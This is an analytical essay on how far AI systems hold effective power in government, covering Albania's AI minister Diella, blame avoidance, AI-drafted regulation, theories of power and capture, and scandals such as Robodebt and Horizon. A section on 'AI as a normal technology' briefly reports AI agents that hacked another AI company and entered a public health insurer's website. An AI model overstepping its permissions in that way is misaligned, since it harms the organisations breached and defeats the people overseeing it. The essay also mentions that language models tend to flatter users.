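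The state agency AKSHI runs Diella, Albania's AI minister, and comes under the prime minister's authority, according to the Tirana Times. At a conference in Berlin in October 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama called Diella his daughter and said she was "very loyal to her father". *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (Tirana Times, 2026) describes him as half joking. The actor, Anila Bisha, had agreed to lend her face and voice to the government website's assistant. She sued the government in February 2026, saying that nobody had asked her about playing a minister. The government calls the lawsuit meaningless.

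There is no public evidence that Diella has decided any tender. ABC Color cites a September 2026 investigation by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, which found that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the network that the project was still in development and that the technical specifications were barely finished. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that nothing public showed the system had become an autonomous decision-maker.

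In November 2026, fourteen months after Diella's appointment, the government presented a new procurement system. Its AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would keep a file on each business so that firms no longer had to collect papers for every bid, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. These tasks mostly involve gathering information and drafting, but the risk analysis could become a ranking of bidders. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, for some procurement work. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports him saying that losing bidders would be able to check every page by hand.

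Diella does work as an assistant. In a video message for the November launch, quoted in 24-ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, the avatar claimed more than 3 million interactions and help with over 160,000 official documents. These are the government's own figures, and at least in mid-2025, the website's older software was producing the documents. Diella gathers information and helps people with forms, which places it several steps lower on the scale than its title implies.

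In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors accused the two top officials of AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, of working with a criminal group to control tenders, according to the Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025). A court placed both women, director Mirlinda Karçanaj and her deputy, under house arrest. The alleged kickbacks included cash hidden in wine boxes, and the authorities ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and money. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

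IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and that the accused had not been indicted by August 2026. Investigators have found no sign that anyone used Diella to rig a contract. AKSHI still ran Diella in September 2026.

The case shows why an incorruptible program would not by itself make tenders honest. Someone has to write the criteria for scoring bids, enter the data and decide when to update the software. In Albania that would be AKSHI, whose leaders are accused of fixing tenders. If they had wanted to favour a company, they could have done so through the criteria, and the losing bidders would have faced a decision that the prime minister had already called incorruptible.

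Diella has a title but no power, like the last Merovingian king in Einhard's account, though Diella never had any power to lose. On the day of the video, the opposition's parliamentary leader, Gazment Bardhi, was already calling Diella a virtual façade to hide the government's thefts. An avatar in national dress invites such suspicion, but a scoring formula on page 60 of a tender document might serve as a front for years without being noticed.

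### Machines as cover

Politicians had reasons to want such a front long before AI. Kent Weaver's paper *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) argues that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians often care more about escaping blame than winning credit. They can escape blame by tying a painful decision to an automatic rule. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) describes how officials follow fixed procedures so that nobody can fault their judgement. An algorithm suits this purpose because it looks neutral and cannot contradict a minister who blames it. In 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm" for unfair exam grades, although his government's regulator had designed the method.

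In an article about Diella for Australia's Lowy Institute, Nina Markovic Khaze repeated an observer's joke about being able to "blame the bot" for unpopular decisions. The clearest example of AI as cover comes from Tasmania. The planning minister, Felix Ellis, supported a luxury hotel's bid for special planning status because of the jobs its developer promised. The state's treasury questioned the figures. Other officials replied that they had used Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot, and found the figures reasonable. In The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026), Bill Browne says it is unclear how Copilot could do that kind of analysis.

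The officials used Copilot to counter the treasury's doubts, though in form they were agreeing with its advice. Nothing obliged them to report an answer they disliked. The models' tendency to agree with the user makes them especially useful for this. Browne also criticises a productivity forecast from New South Wales that repeatedly described its modelling as "powered by Faethm AI" without properly explaining it.

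It is less certain whether algorithms protect anyone from blame. Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy tested this in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-Makers* (2024), with two survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. Participants read about a judge who followed or rejected an algorithm's advice. The algorithm did not reliably shift blame in either case, and it made no more difference than other sources of advice. Participants blamed the judge more if they thought following the algorithm meant giving up responsibility for the decision.

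This doesn't refute the blame-avoidance theory, because politicians act on what they expect voters to think. Albright's results from Kentucky suggest that judges feel safer when an official recommendation supports them. The experiments also told participants who the judge was, whereas a person who loses a benefit because of a score may never learn which minister bought the program or who set its threshold.

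A politician who uses this kind of cover can also lose some control. If Rama did let Diella score bids, overruling it would look like the corruption he promised to end, so he might feel bound by results he disliked. He could still change the criteria before the next tender, but changing the result of the last one would require an embarrassing explanation. An AI system introduced as a front could gain effective authority because people believed in it.

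### Better-looking paperwork

The economist James Broughel expects American agencies to use AI to produce better justifications for decisions they would have made anyway. His essay *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) replies to Nick Caputo, a legal scholar who argued that AI could make bureaucracies easier to inspect. Broughel objects that this assumes agencies publish the reasoning they actually used. In his view, the formal process is largely for show while other forces shape the decision. AI can improve an agency's capacity without changing what its officials gain from a given result. In a note on the essay, Caputo describes the danger as "scrutability theater", a display of openness by agencies that carry on much as before.

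Broughel's main example is how American agencies make regulations. An agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and then issues a final rule with its reasons. If it ignores an important comment, a court may strike the rule down. A detailed comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer's time, so the effort suggested that the sender had something at stake. AI lets anyone produce such comments easily. Agencies may then discount them all, so people who know the subject have less reason to write.

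The economist George Akerlof argued that when buyers can't tell good used cars from bad, they won't pay a good car's price, so owners of good cars stop selling. The same argument applies to public comments on regulations. Comments were already easy to fake before language models. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet regulation were fabricated.

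In the fertiliser case, a department that had already settled on 170 kilograms a hectare could ask an AI system to answer every objection. A judge would see a complete and courteous record, even if no official had read any of the letters. The department would keep its power, and the public would find it harder to tell that the consultation had changed nothing.

Broughel's own evidence complicates his view that the comment process is mostly a formality. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, surveyed 52 offices that write rules, and almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. Officials were describing their own work and may have overstated how much they responded to comments. Still, the survey suggests that the process had some effect on rules, which could be lost now that comments take little effort to produce.

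Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives, and probably new laws, but thinks AI could help create those incentives. Congress, courts and citizens could use it to check an agency's reasons. An environmental group could use a system to compare the department's replies with all 50,000 letters, which no volunteer could do by hand. This would expose replies that missed the point, but it would do less to expose a motive that nobody wrote down, because the system would read the same public record as the judge.

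Incentives also explain a policy's direction better than its details. An agency that wants fewer rules will use AI to get them, as Broughel would expect. But its leaders may have no opinion on whether an exemption covers farms of 20 hectares or 30. If the AI's draft contains 20 and nobody objects, the system has settled that point, even though the politicians got the policy they wanted. The two readings can therefore both be right about the same regulation.

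### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason to expect people to stay in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed societies deeply but took decades to do so. Better AI methods have to become useful products, and organisations then have to change their habits, staff and rules to use them. This happens slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. One of their examples is a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When researchers tested the tool in practice, it missed about two-thirds of cases.

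Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what people allow it to do. A very capable program with no authority to spend money cannot spend it. People can control a system without approving every output, by auditing samples, limiting its permissions or shutting it down when it behaves oddly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control.

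The uses of AI in the table fit this picture fairly well. Governments have given language models limited tasks, and Albania has found writing the specifications for its AI minister's job much harder than appointing it. But officials can start using a chatbot far faster than a government can reform procurement. Rosário had ChatGPT write a law without needing a new department. Narayanan and Kapoor can correctly reply that casual use is not the same as reorganising an institution around AI, but a draft can influence a vote without any reorganisation.

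Some evidence also counts against their confidence in control. In 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked another AI company, and one of them got into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, while collecting data. The Point mentions both incidents but treats human misuse of AI as the more immediate danger. Neither incident gave an AI system a say in what a government does, but they show that limiting a program's permissions is harder than it sounds.

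The normal-technology view has a bigger gap when applied to ministers, because Narayanan and Kapoor mainly ask whether people can stop AI systems from doing harm. A minister might have every control they recommend, including audits and an off switch, and still approve every draft that reaches her. But they do treat the concentration of power and the erosion of democracy as serious risks of AI, so their essay is less reassuring about politics than its title may suggest.

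### Whose aims?

No documented case shows an AI system setting a government's aims. Rama wanted credit for fighting corruption, Musk's office wanted half of the regulations gone, and Rosário wanted free replacements for stolen water meters. The plans in the Emirates come closest, because a system that regularly proposes new laws could influence what the government tries to do next, but ministers would still have to adopt its proposals. AI systems have already supplied some of the details of policies, including the deadline in Porto Alegre and the American tool's assessment of which rules the law required.

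Records of official AI systems are more reliable than records of officials' private use. Governments often announce the tools they adopt, and large systems leave contracts and specifications that journalists can request. It would be hard for a government to hand its budget to a program without many people knowing. But the councillors in Porto Alegre learned that ChatGPT had been used only because Rosário told them, and a minister who asks a chatbot on her own phone what her priorities should be may leave no record outside her account and the supplier's servers.

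## Why does agreement not show who is in charge?

Suppose an agriculture minister accepts 98 per cent of the drafts her AI system prepares. She may read each draft carefully and find nearly all of them right, or she may sign them unread. Or the system may have learned from her past corrections to propose what she wants. In all three cases, her papers would show the same long run of approved drafts with a few changes.

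This is observational equivalence, in which different arrangements of power produce the same visible record. It matters here because the three explanations differ on who holds power.

| Explanation | Ordinary drafts | A draft against her stated wish | Who settles the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reading | She accepts nearly all | She usually rejects it | The minister, among the options she sees |
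| Blind signing | She accepts nearly all | She usually accepts it | The system, or whoever set it up |
| A system that has learned her wishes | She accepts nearly all | It hardly ever appears | Mostly the minister |

In the last row, the minister may get her way without ever opening a file. This row also covers a politician who uses an AI system as a front, because a system she has trained or instructed to agree with her will produce drafts she has no reason to change.

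### What a thousand signatures are worth

Probability theory gives a rule for weighing evidence between two explanations. The new odds of the first against the second are the old odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is under the first than under the second.

Suppose an auditor thinks the minister is equally likely to read drafts carefully or sign them blindly, and expects her to accept 98 per cent of them either way. Each acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.98, which is 1. After a thousand acceptances the odds are still even, so the auditor has learned nothing about whether the minister reads the drafts.

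The result depends on both explanations predicting the same rate. If the auditor expected a careful reader to accept 98 per cent and a blind signer 99 per cent, then 980 acceptances and 20 rejections would favour careful reading by about fifty to one. If he swapped the two guesses, the same counts would favour blind signing by fifty to one. Nobody knows these rates to within a percentage point, so any conclusion drawn from the total would depend on the auditor's guesses. The measured override rates of clerks and police officers have the same weakness.

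One unusual case can be worth more than the whole pile. Suppose the minister has said publicly that small farms should be exempt from the fertiliser limit, and a draft arrives that includes them. A careful reader would probably reject it, say with probability 0.9. A blind signer might still reject it if an aide warned her, say with probability 0.1. If she rejects the draft, the probability that she reads carefully becomes

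(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

so a single rejection raises it from 50 to 90 per cent. If she signs the draft, it falls to 10 per cent. A second, independent rejection would take it to almost 99 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and a rejection is weaker evidence if they are closer together. If the minister has an excellent aide who catches most contradictions, she might reject the draft with probability 0.4 even when she signs without reading. If she reads carefully, the draft might sometimes persuade her, so that she rejects it with probability 0.6. One rejection then raises the probability that she reads carefully to only 60 per cent. Her care may also vary by subject. She may read everything about small farms, which she cares about, and nothing about storage tanks.

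If the system has learned the minister's wishes, contradictions of this kind hardly ever reach her. Suppose drafts written without regard to her wishes would contradict one of them in 2 per cent of files. An auditor should then find about twenty contradictions in a thousand files. If the auditor finds none, the agreement is very unlikely to be luck. But the system may have adapted to the minister, she may have adapted to the system, or both may have followed the same specialists in her department.

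Even when two arrangements fit the same record, a case in which they would lead to different behaviour can tell them apart without anyone having to guess at intentions. Niu's data could not show whether digital administrations with few recorded AI failures were safer or just less likely to report failures. Niu goes too far, however, in concluding that trust in them rests entirely on assumptions about their intent, which nobody can observe.

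### Did Congress control the Federal Trade Commission?

American political scientists faced this problem long before AI, when they argued about whether Congress controlled the agencies it had created. Many thought it did not, because committees rarely held hearings about the agencies and approved their budgets and appointments with little discussion, and members often knew little about their work.

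In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran replied that the same facts fit the opposite theory. If an agency's leaders know that Congress can cut their budget, influence who succeeds them or put them through a hostile hearing, they will avoid provoking it. Congress will then rarely need to do any of these things, and an outsider will see almost no oversight.

In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich described the rule of anticipated reactions, by which people with power often get their way without acting because others work out what they would object to and avoid it. A drafting system can behave similarly if its supplier tunes it on accepted drafts, because the tuning makes it better at producing drafts that the minister accepts.

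To decide between the theories, Weingast and Moran looked for a time when Congress's wishes changed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition and consumer law. In the 1970s it sued the largest oil and cereal companies, investigated undertakers and used-car dealers, and tried to restrict television advertising to children. In 1979 senators attacked the agency in public hearings, and over the next two years Congress halted several of its projects. The press concluded that the FTC had been out of control for years.

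Weingast and Moran thought the FTC had been doing what its old overseers in Congress wanted, and that those overseers had then been replaced. As late as 1977, Congress was complaining that the FTC made rules too slowly. But the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the agency lost nearly all its members after the 1976 election, and only two of its six members in 1977 had served the year before. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, rates legislators from 0 to 100, with higher ratings for more liberal voting. The subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38.

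Their statistical evidence came from the FTC's choice of cases between 1964 and 1976. When the subcommittee had higher ratings, the commission brought a larger share of its cases under the Truth in Lending Act, a new consumer law, and a smaller share under an older law that protected small businesses. They took this to mean that the agency followed its overseers. The data on cases end before the upheaval, so they predicted the sharp drop in lending cases after it but did not observe it. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (Weingast and Moran 1983) sets out the formal model and the full test.

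The 1982 article quickly drew objections. In a letter to Regulation, the magazine that had published it, the law lecturer Paul Chassy gave other reasons for the changing caseload. He said small-business cases had fallen because a chairman left, and consumer cases because the commission had switched from suing individual firms to writing general rules. He added that the subcommittee's new chairman, Wendell Ford, had a low liberal rating but a good record on consumer protection. Robert Katzmann of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, objected that the study ignored the House of Representatives. The turnover had also coincided with more skilful business lobbying and declining public faith in regulation.

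Terry Moe's 1987 critique added the president to the explanation. According to the anonymous student notes in Wikisum's *Moe*, he argued that the theory showed how Congress might control an agency but not that it did. President Nixon had appointed two chairmen in a row who removed the patronage staff and made the FTC active, while many members of Congress resisted because they valued those jobs. Moe also thought the statistical results were spurious. Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, which covers the 1983 paper, adds that the paper's statistics had serious problems and that the pair later redid the work.

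These objections weaken the finding about the FTC more than the logical point that rare hearings are poor evidence of independence. That point holds whoever controlled the commission. Moe's objection also applies to the minister's office, where her drafts and wishes might change together because both follow the prime minister.

Moe asked how much freedom an agency has before Congress reacts. A minister's power through anticipated reactions has a similar limit, because it covers only the wishes she would notice being ignored. A system tuned on her approval might learn never to touch small farms, because she always notices when it does, but learn nothing from her about how she would want manure tanks inspected. She would then control what it does about small farms without reading anything it writes, but have no control over how it handles inspections.

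Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, took a more direct approach by surveying federal executives in 2007 and 2008. They got at least partial answers from 2,225 people in 128 agencies and bureaus, about a third of those they approached. Where more congressional committees were involved with an agency, its executives reported that Congress had less influence compared with the White House. Counting hearings might have suggested the opposite. Clinton and colleagues warn that visible oversight may even indicate a lack of influence, since committees may be most active where they have already failed to direct an agency.

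Surveying officials is a sensible place to start with AI too, because they can report pressure that leaves no public trace. But they can report only the influences they know about. An executive who knows which senator she worries about may have no idea that a ranking program selected the studies that formed her opinion.

### Dahl's test

Dahl (1958), in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, examined the popular belief that "they" run things, whether "they" are bankers, old families or a party boss. He noted that this belief can be made almost impossible to disprove. If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, believers can say that a hidden group does. If that group turns out not to rule either, they can say that another group is behind it.

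Anyone who claims that AI secretly governs can explain away contrary evidence in the same way. When the minister rejects a draft, a determined believer can say that the system let her win on something trivial. Anyone who makes the claim seriously has to say beforehand what evidence would count against it.

Dahl proposed a strict test. The supposed rulers must be a well-defined group, and they must regularly get their way in a fair sample of important decisions where their preferences conflict with those of other likely groups. He complained that neither C. Wright Mills nor Floyd Hunter, the best-known writers on American elites, had tried to examine such cases. The sociologist William Domhoff objects that Dahl turned an argument about who has power into one about method.

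The case of the small farms is Dahl's test on a small scale. To apply the test more widely, a researcher would first have to specify an AI system, because "AI" is not a well-defined group. The system's "preference" could be defined as what it recommends without being told the minister's view. The sample would have to include important decisions, because a minister could win every dispute over minor wording and still have little influence on policy. Dahl also warned against generalising from one area of policy to others, so a system that prevailed on fertiliser might have no influence on fishing quotas.

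Researchers often have to guess what the members of a hidden human elite wanted. With a program, they can ask for its recommendation before the minister states a view, save the answer and compare it with the final rule. This makes Dahl's test easier to apply to software than to a group such as bankers. But the test needs open conflict, and power can also work by preventing conflict.

### Questions that never reach the minister

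In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised Dahl for studying who won the disputes that reached the agenda but not who kept other disputes off it. They imagined a university teacher who resolves to raise a grievance at a faculty meeting but stays silent, so that someone reading the minutes would find no disagreement. He may fear looking disloyal, or expect to be alone.

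If no draft in the minister's office ever mentions a ban on winter spreading, the ban can't appear in a sample of conflicts. The minister could overrule the system in every dispute that reached her and still have no say over which disputes did. A researcher who applied Dahl's test to her files would conclude that she was firmly in charge, because the test would cover only the disputes that reached her.

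Dahl's defenders replied that people could imagine suppressed issues but had no way to study events that did not happen. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) answers this well by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where one company, US Steel, dominated the economy, did not act until 1962. US Steel had done little openly to prevent a law. Crenson argued that its reputation for power was enough to keep the subject off the agenda. The contrast with East Chicago made it possible to see that the issue was missing from Gary's politics.

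Two towns always differ in other ways, so a comparison like this can't establish the cause on its own, but it does show where to look. For example, if several countries with similar rivers debated winter bans and one never did, a researcher could check whether that country's ministry searched for evidence differently.

### When one system informs everyone

Steven Lukes took the argument further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He thought the most effective power prevents conflict by shaping what people want. People then accept an arrangement because they think it natural or can't imagine another, so they have no complaints for anyone to keep off the agenda.

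Suppose the minister asks a chatbot in May what a reasonable fertiliser limit would be, and it persuades her that the answer is 170 kilograms a hectare. In June her department's system, built on the same model, drafts a rule with that limit. She reads every word and approves it because it is what she wants. Dahl's test would show no conflict, and the search for missing options may not reveal any either, since she has seen the alternatives and dislikes them. The result looks the same as if the system had learned her wishes, but here the model shaped them.

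The farmers and anglers who might have objected could also have learned about river pollution from the same model. A much weaker form of this dependence is familiar in human government. Congress is supposed to check the executive branch, but *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise* (Richardson, 2019) describes how it relies on that branch for budget figures, expert testimony and reports on new problems, often through a process that the president's budget office coordinates.

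Members of Congress also hear complaints from home. In their reply to Chassy and Katzmann, printed with the letters in Regulation, Weingast and Moran argued that members judge whether a programme works by listening to their constituents, and seldom by studying it. This takes little effort and detects problems fairly well as long as constituents form their opinions independently. If voters ask an AI system whether a rule is fair, and the ministry wrote the rule with the same system, a politician can infer much less from the voters' silence.

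Lukes's theory is also the easiest of these to abuse. To claim that someone has shaped a person's wishes against her interests, a critic has to say what her real interests are, and that person may reasonably answer that she knows them better. Outside influences also shape everyone's wishes, so influence alone does not show that someone is being ruled. A minister who changes her mind after reading a good study, for example, has learned something.

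One test is whether the minister would have reached the same decision with a different adviser. If she would also have settled on 170 after reading the studies herself or asking a rival model, the evidence probably persuaded her. If models from different suppliers would have led her to 150, 170 and 200, each with equal confidence, her decision depended heavily on which model she used. This test doesn't require us to define her real interests, but it can't detect a bias that all the models share. Most people also still have other sources of information, such as newspapers, neighbours and their own eyes. An angler who finds dead fish, for example, can tell that something is wrong without asking a model.

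### Capture without a captor

Economists and lawyers study a related problem called capture, in which an institution serves the interests of a group it should be controlling. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A few firms with a lot at stake can organise and offer politicians votes and money, while millions of consumers each lose too little to organise in response. In one test, Stigler looked at the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many lorries, and lower where railways faced more direct competition from road haulage.

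Stigler's theory made capture easy to suspect, but a rule that suits an industry may also suit the public. Airlines and passengers, for example, both benefit from rules that prevent crashes. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore asked for a higher standard of proof in their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Researchers have to state what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. They also need evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

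The requirement of intent is hard to apply to AI. A drafting system owns no shares and has no evident interest in how much fertiliser farmers use. Its supplier does have interests, so some cases would meet the standard as it stands. Suppose the supplier ran data centres and the ministry were writing a rule on how much water data centres may take from rivers. If emails showed that the supplier's managers had told engineers to make the model favour loose limits, and the rule then became looser than the evidence supported, this would be ordinary capture, carried out through the model.

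The fertiliser rule is a harder case. If the supplier trained its model to please customers in general, and this happened to make the model favour farmers over anglers, nobody intended the result. By Carpenter and Moss's standard that isn't capture, and rightly so, because the standard is meant to stop people from accusing an industry of capture just because they dislike a policy. But effective authority may still have moved, so the absence of capture doesn't show that the ministry still decides.

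In a chapter of the same book, James Kwak described a less deliberate kind of influence. He argued that financial regulators before the 2008 crisis often adopted the banks' view of the world because they admired bankers, moved in the same circles and saw them as people like themselves. He called this cultural capture. It is hard to prove, because regulators who share the banks' opinions may simply have found them convincing. Officials in a ministry could similarly pick up the way a model weighs and phrases things, without the model's supplier asking for anything.

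A researcher can establish the direction and cause of a shift without proving that anyone intended it. Suppose drafts moved towards the supplier's interests after an update and moved back when the ministry restored the old version. That would be strong evidence that the update caused the change, even if everyone at the supplier was surprised by it. It would justify replacing the system, but not accusing the company of corruption.

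### Small steps and vague boundaries

The minister's office would probably hand over its judgement gradually. First the department lets the system search for studies, because the files have grown too long. Later it adds summaries, ranked options and then first drafts, because last year's rules came out late. Two specialists retire, and the finance department leaves their posts empty. Each step has a sensible reason, and in each proposal officials compare the new arrangement with the one just before it.

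Niu calls this procedural drift and links it to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on how organisations come to treat warning signs as normal. Vaughan studied the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights. Each time they judged the damage acceptable, partly because the shuttle had flown safely with similar damage before, so the range of damage they accepted grew.

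An alarm that compares each period with the one before can miss a very large change. Suppose a ministry could measure the share of rules on which some official had formed an independent view before the minister signed. Over ten years, the share falls from 90 to 10 per cent, by two points every quarter. An alarm set to go off when the share drops by more than five points in a quarter would never go off during that decade. If it compared each quarter with the first one, it would go off after nine months.

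Nobody could say in which quarter the minister stopped governing. This is an example of the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. The boundary is unclear, but a full heap is still easy to tell from a single grain. In the same way, a ministry where officials think independently about 90 per cent of rules differs plainly from one where they do so for 10 per cent, even if people disagree about 50 per cent. Legislators often draw sharp lines across gradual changes. Many countries, for example, let people vote from their eighteenth birthday, although people mature gradually.

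Gradual change and observational equivalence are therefore different obstacles. Slow change keeps people from comparing the beginning with the end. With observational equivalence, they would learn nothing from the comparison, because their records look the same at both points. A ministry that logs only signatures has both problems, since the minister signs every rule in the first year and in the tenth.

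Some of the steps may also matter more than they seem to at the time. In the mathematical model of skill and reliance described earlier, an office that crosses a certain boundary drifts towards dependence unless something pushes it back, but staff would notice nothing unusual on the day it crossed. Some events in real ministries are easier to see, such as the renewal of a supplier's contract or the retirement of the last person who can judge a study of river chemistry. Both have a date and paperwork that somebody in the department must sign, though neither proves that power has moved.

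## How have automated public decisions come to light?

People have mostly learned about automated public decisions when the decisions went wrong. Four scandals are documented well enough to date the steps from first complaint to official admission: the British Post Office's Horizon accounts, childcare benefits in the Netherlands, Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system and Australia's Robodebt. None involved a language model, and in three of the four the software mostly added up or compared figures.

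### What the four systems did

Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaged earnings to calculate welfare debts. People on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, because the law tied each payment to what they had actually earned in that fortnight. The government compared these reports with the pay employers had declared to the tax office. If the totals differed and the person did not explain why, a program spread the employer's figure evenly over the period, often a whole year. It then charged the person for every fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit they had received.

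Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while she was on benefits from January to June. The program would divide A$26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each. She would have to pay back benefits she had been entitled to, possibly with a 10 per cent penalty.

Before Robodebt, officials checked about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand and asked employers for details when necessary. Robodebt set out to process 866,857, according to the overview by the Royal Commission that investigated it, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

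In October 2013, MiDAS began automatically ruling that people had committed fraud, and it also searched six years of earlier claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. A union newspaper reported that the state later re-examined 22,427 of the rulings and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 per cent (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). A full review of 62,784 cases then reversed 85 per cent of the accusations, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017).

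Horizon was accounting software built by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. The Post Office began installing it in 1999 to record sales and cash in its branches, many of them run by independent sub-postmasters. Faults in the software made money appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make up the difference and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

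The Dutch case combined a risk score with a harsh rule. From 2013 the tax authority used a statistical model, trained on past applications, to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. Lacking Dutch nationality could raise the score. Parents who had made a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of their own share of the fees, could then have to repay a whole year's benefit. Separately, a fraud team stopped payments to hundreds of parents at once because it suspected the agency that looked after their children.

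### From complaint to admission

| Case | In use from | First complaint | Public exposure | Official admission | Start to exposure | Exposure to admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1999 | 2000 | May 2009 | December 2019 | About 10 years | 10 years 7 months |
| Dutch benefits | 2013 | 2014 | August 2017 | June 2019 | About 4 years | 1 year 10 months |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | By 2015 | 2015 | December 2016 | 1–2 years | 1–2 years |
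| Robodebt | Early 2015 | By June 2016 | December 2016 | November 2019 | Nearly 2 years | 2 years 11 months |

An admission here means the point at which the responsible body first publicly conceded that its decisions or method had been wrong. In Michigan, that was the review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In Australia, it was the announcement on 19 November 2019 that the government would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone. Scott Morrison, then prime minister, did not apologise until June 2020, according to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024), so a definition that required an apology would date the Australian admission seven months later.

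| Case | People harmed | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | More than 900 convicted, and thousands more who lost money | Sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates, *Computer Weekly*, the High Court |
| Dutch benefits | About 26,000 parents on early estimates, over 40,000 recognised since | A parents' lawyer, the National Ombudsman, *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, two members of parliament |
| MiDAS | About 40,000 people wrongly accused | Claimants and their lawyers, the state auditor |
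| Robodebt | 381,000 people refunded | Recipients, the MP Andrew Wilkie, the press, two Federal Court cases |

The Robodebt total is the lowest of several. A minister cited 433,000 victims in The New Daily (2023), and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives more than 500,000. The larger totals presumably include people whose debts the government cancelled before they paid anything. Compensation has taken longer still, with the Federal Court approving a further settlement of A$475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

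Robodebt became public within three months of its full launch. In September 2016 the department went from a trial involving about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Wilkie publicised his constituents' complaints on 6 December, and by January newspapers were reporting many debts that were plainly wrong. Newspaper readers could therefore have known about the problems almost three years before court cases forced the government to concede them, although the Global Observatory's *Political Machines* describes the system as running for years before legal challenges revealed its flaws.

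Surprisingly few people complained about these debts to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official whose job was to receive such complaints. The Ombudsman got 331 from November 2016 to March 2017, according to an answer given to the Parliament of Australia. By late January 2017 the program had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, so roughly one in 300 of them complained to the Ombudsman. Others went to the department, their MP or a journalist, and many probably paid because they assumed the government was right.

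Exposure took much longer at the Post Office, partly because the hundreds of sub-postmasters affected could each see only their own branch's accounts. Many recalled the helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem. In May 2009 *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, and that November a group met in a village hall in Warwickshire and discovered how similar their cases were.

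An official investigation can prolong the delay. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that Robodebt's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers and departments then quoted his report against critics, including a Senate committee. But the Ombudsman had relied partly on what officials told him. They had given him a 2014 legal opinion that cast doubt on income averaging, along with a false explanation of why the opinion no longer applied.

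That opinion is one of three in which a lawyer described the problem in writing long before the admission. The Australian opinion came about five years before the admission, when the scheme had not yet started. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about known faults. The Post Office did not concede anything of the kind for more than six years. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority, wrote that the authority had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. The State Secretary admitted mistakes 27 months later. The public saw none of these documents until after the admissions.

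Ordinary staff also noticed problems. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes a frontline official who objected that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act". Plenty of people inside these organisations privately recognised the problems, but no one there had both the knowledge and the power to stop the scheme, and staff had no safe way to tell people outside.

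### How far did the machine decide?

MiDAS is the strongest evidence for the claim that a machine decided. Its fraud rulings took effect without anyone examining the case, and the state cut off people's benefits and took money from them. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which a program cannot establish by comparing two sets of records. But state officials had decided to let the software make these rulings, and they kept the power to stop it, which they used in August 2015.

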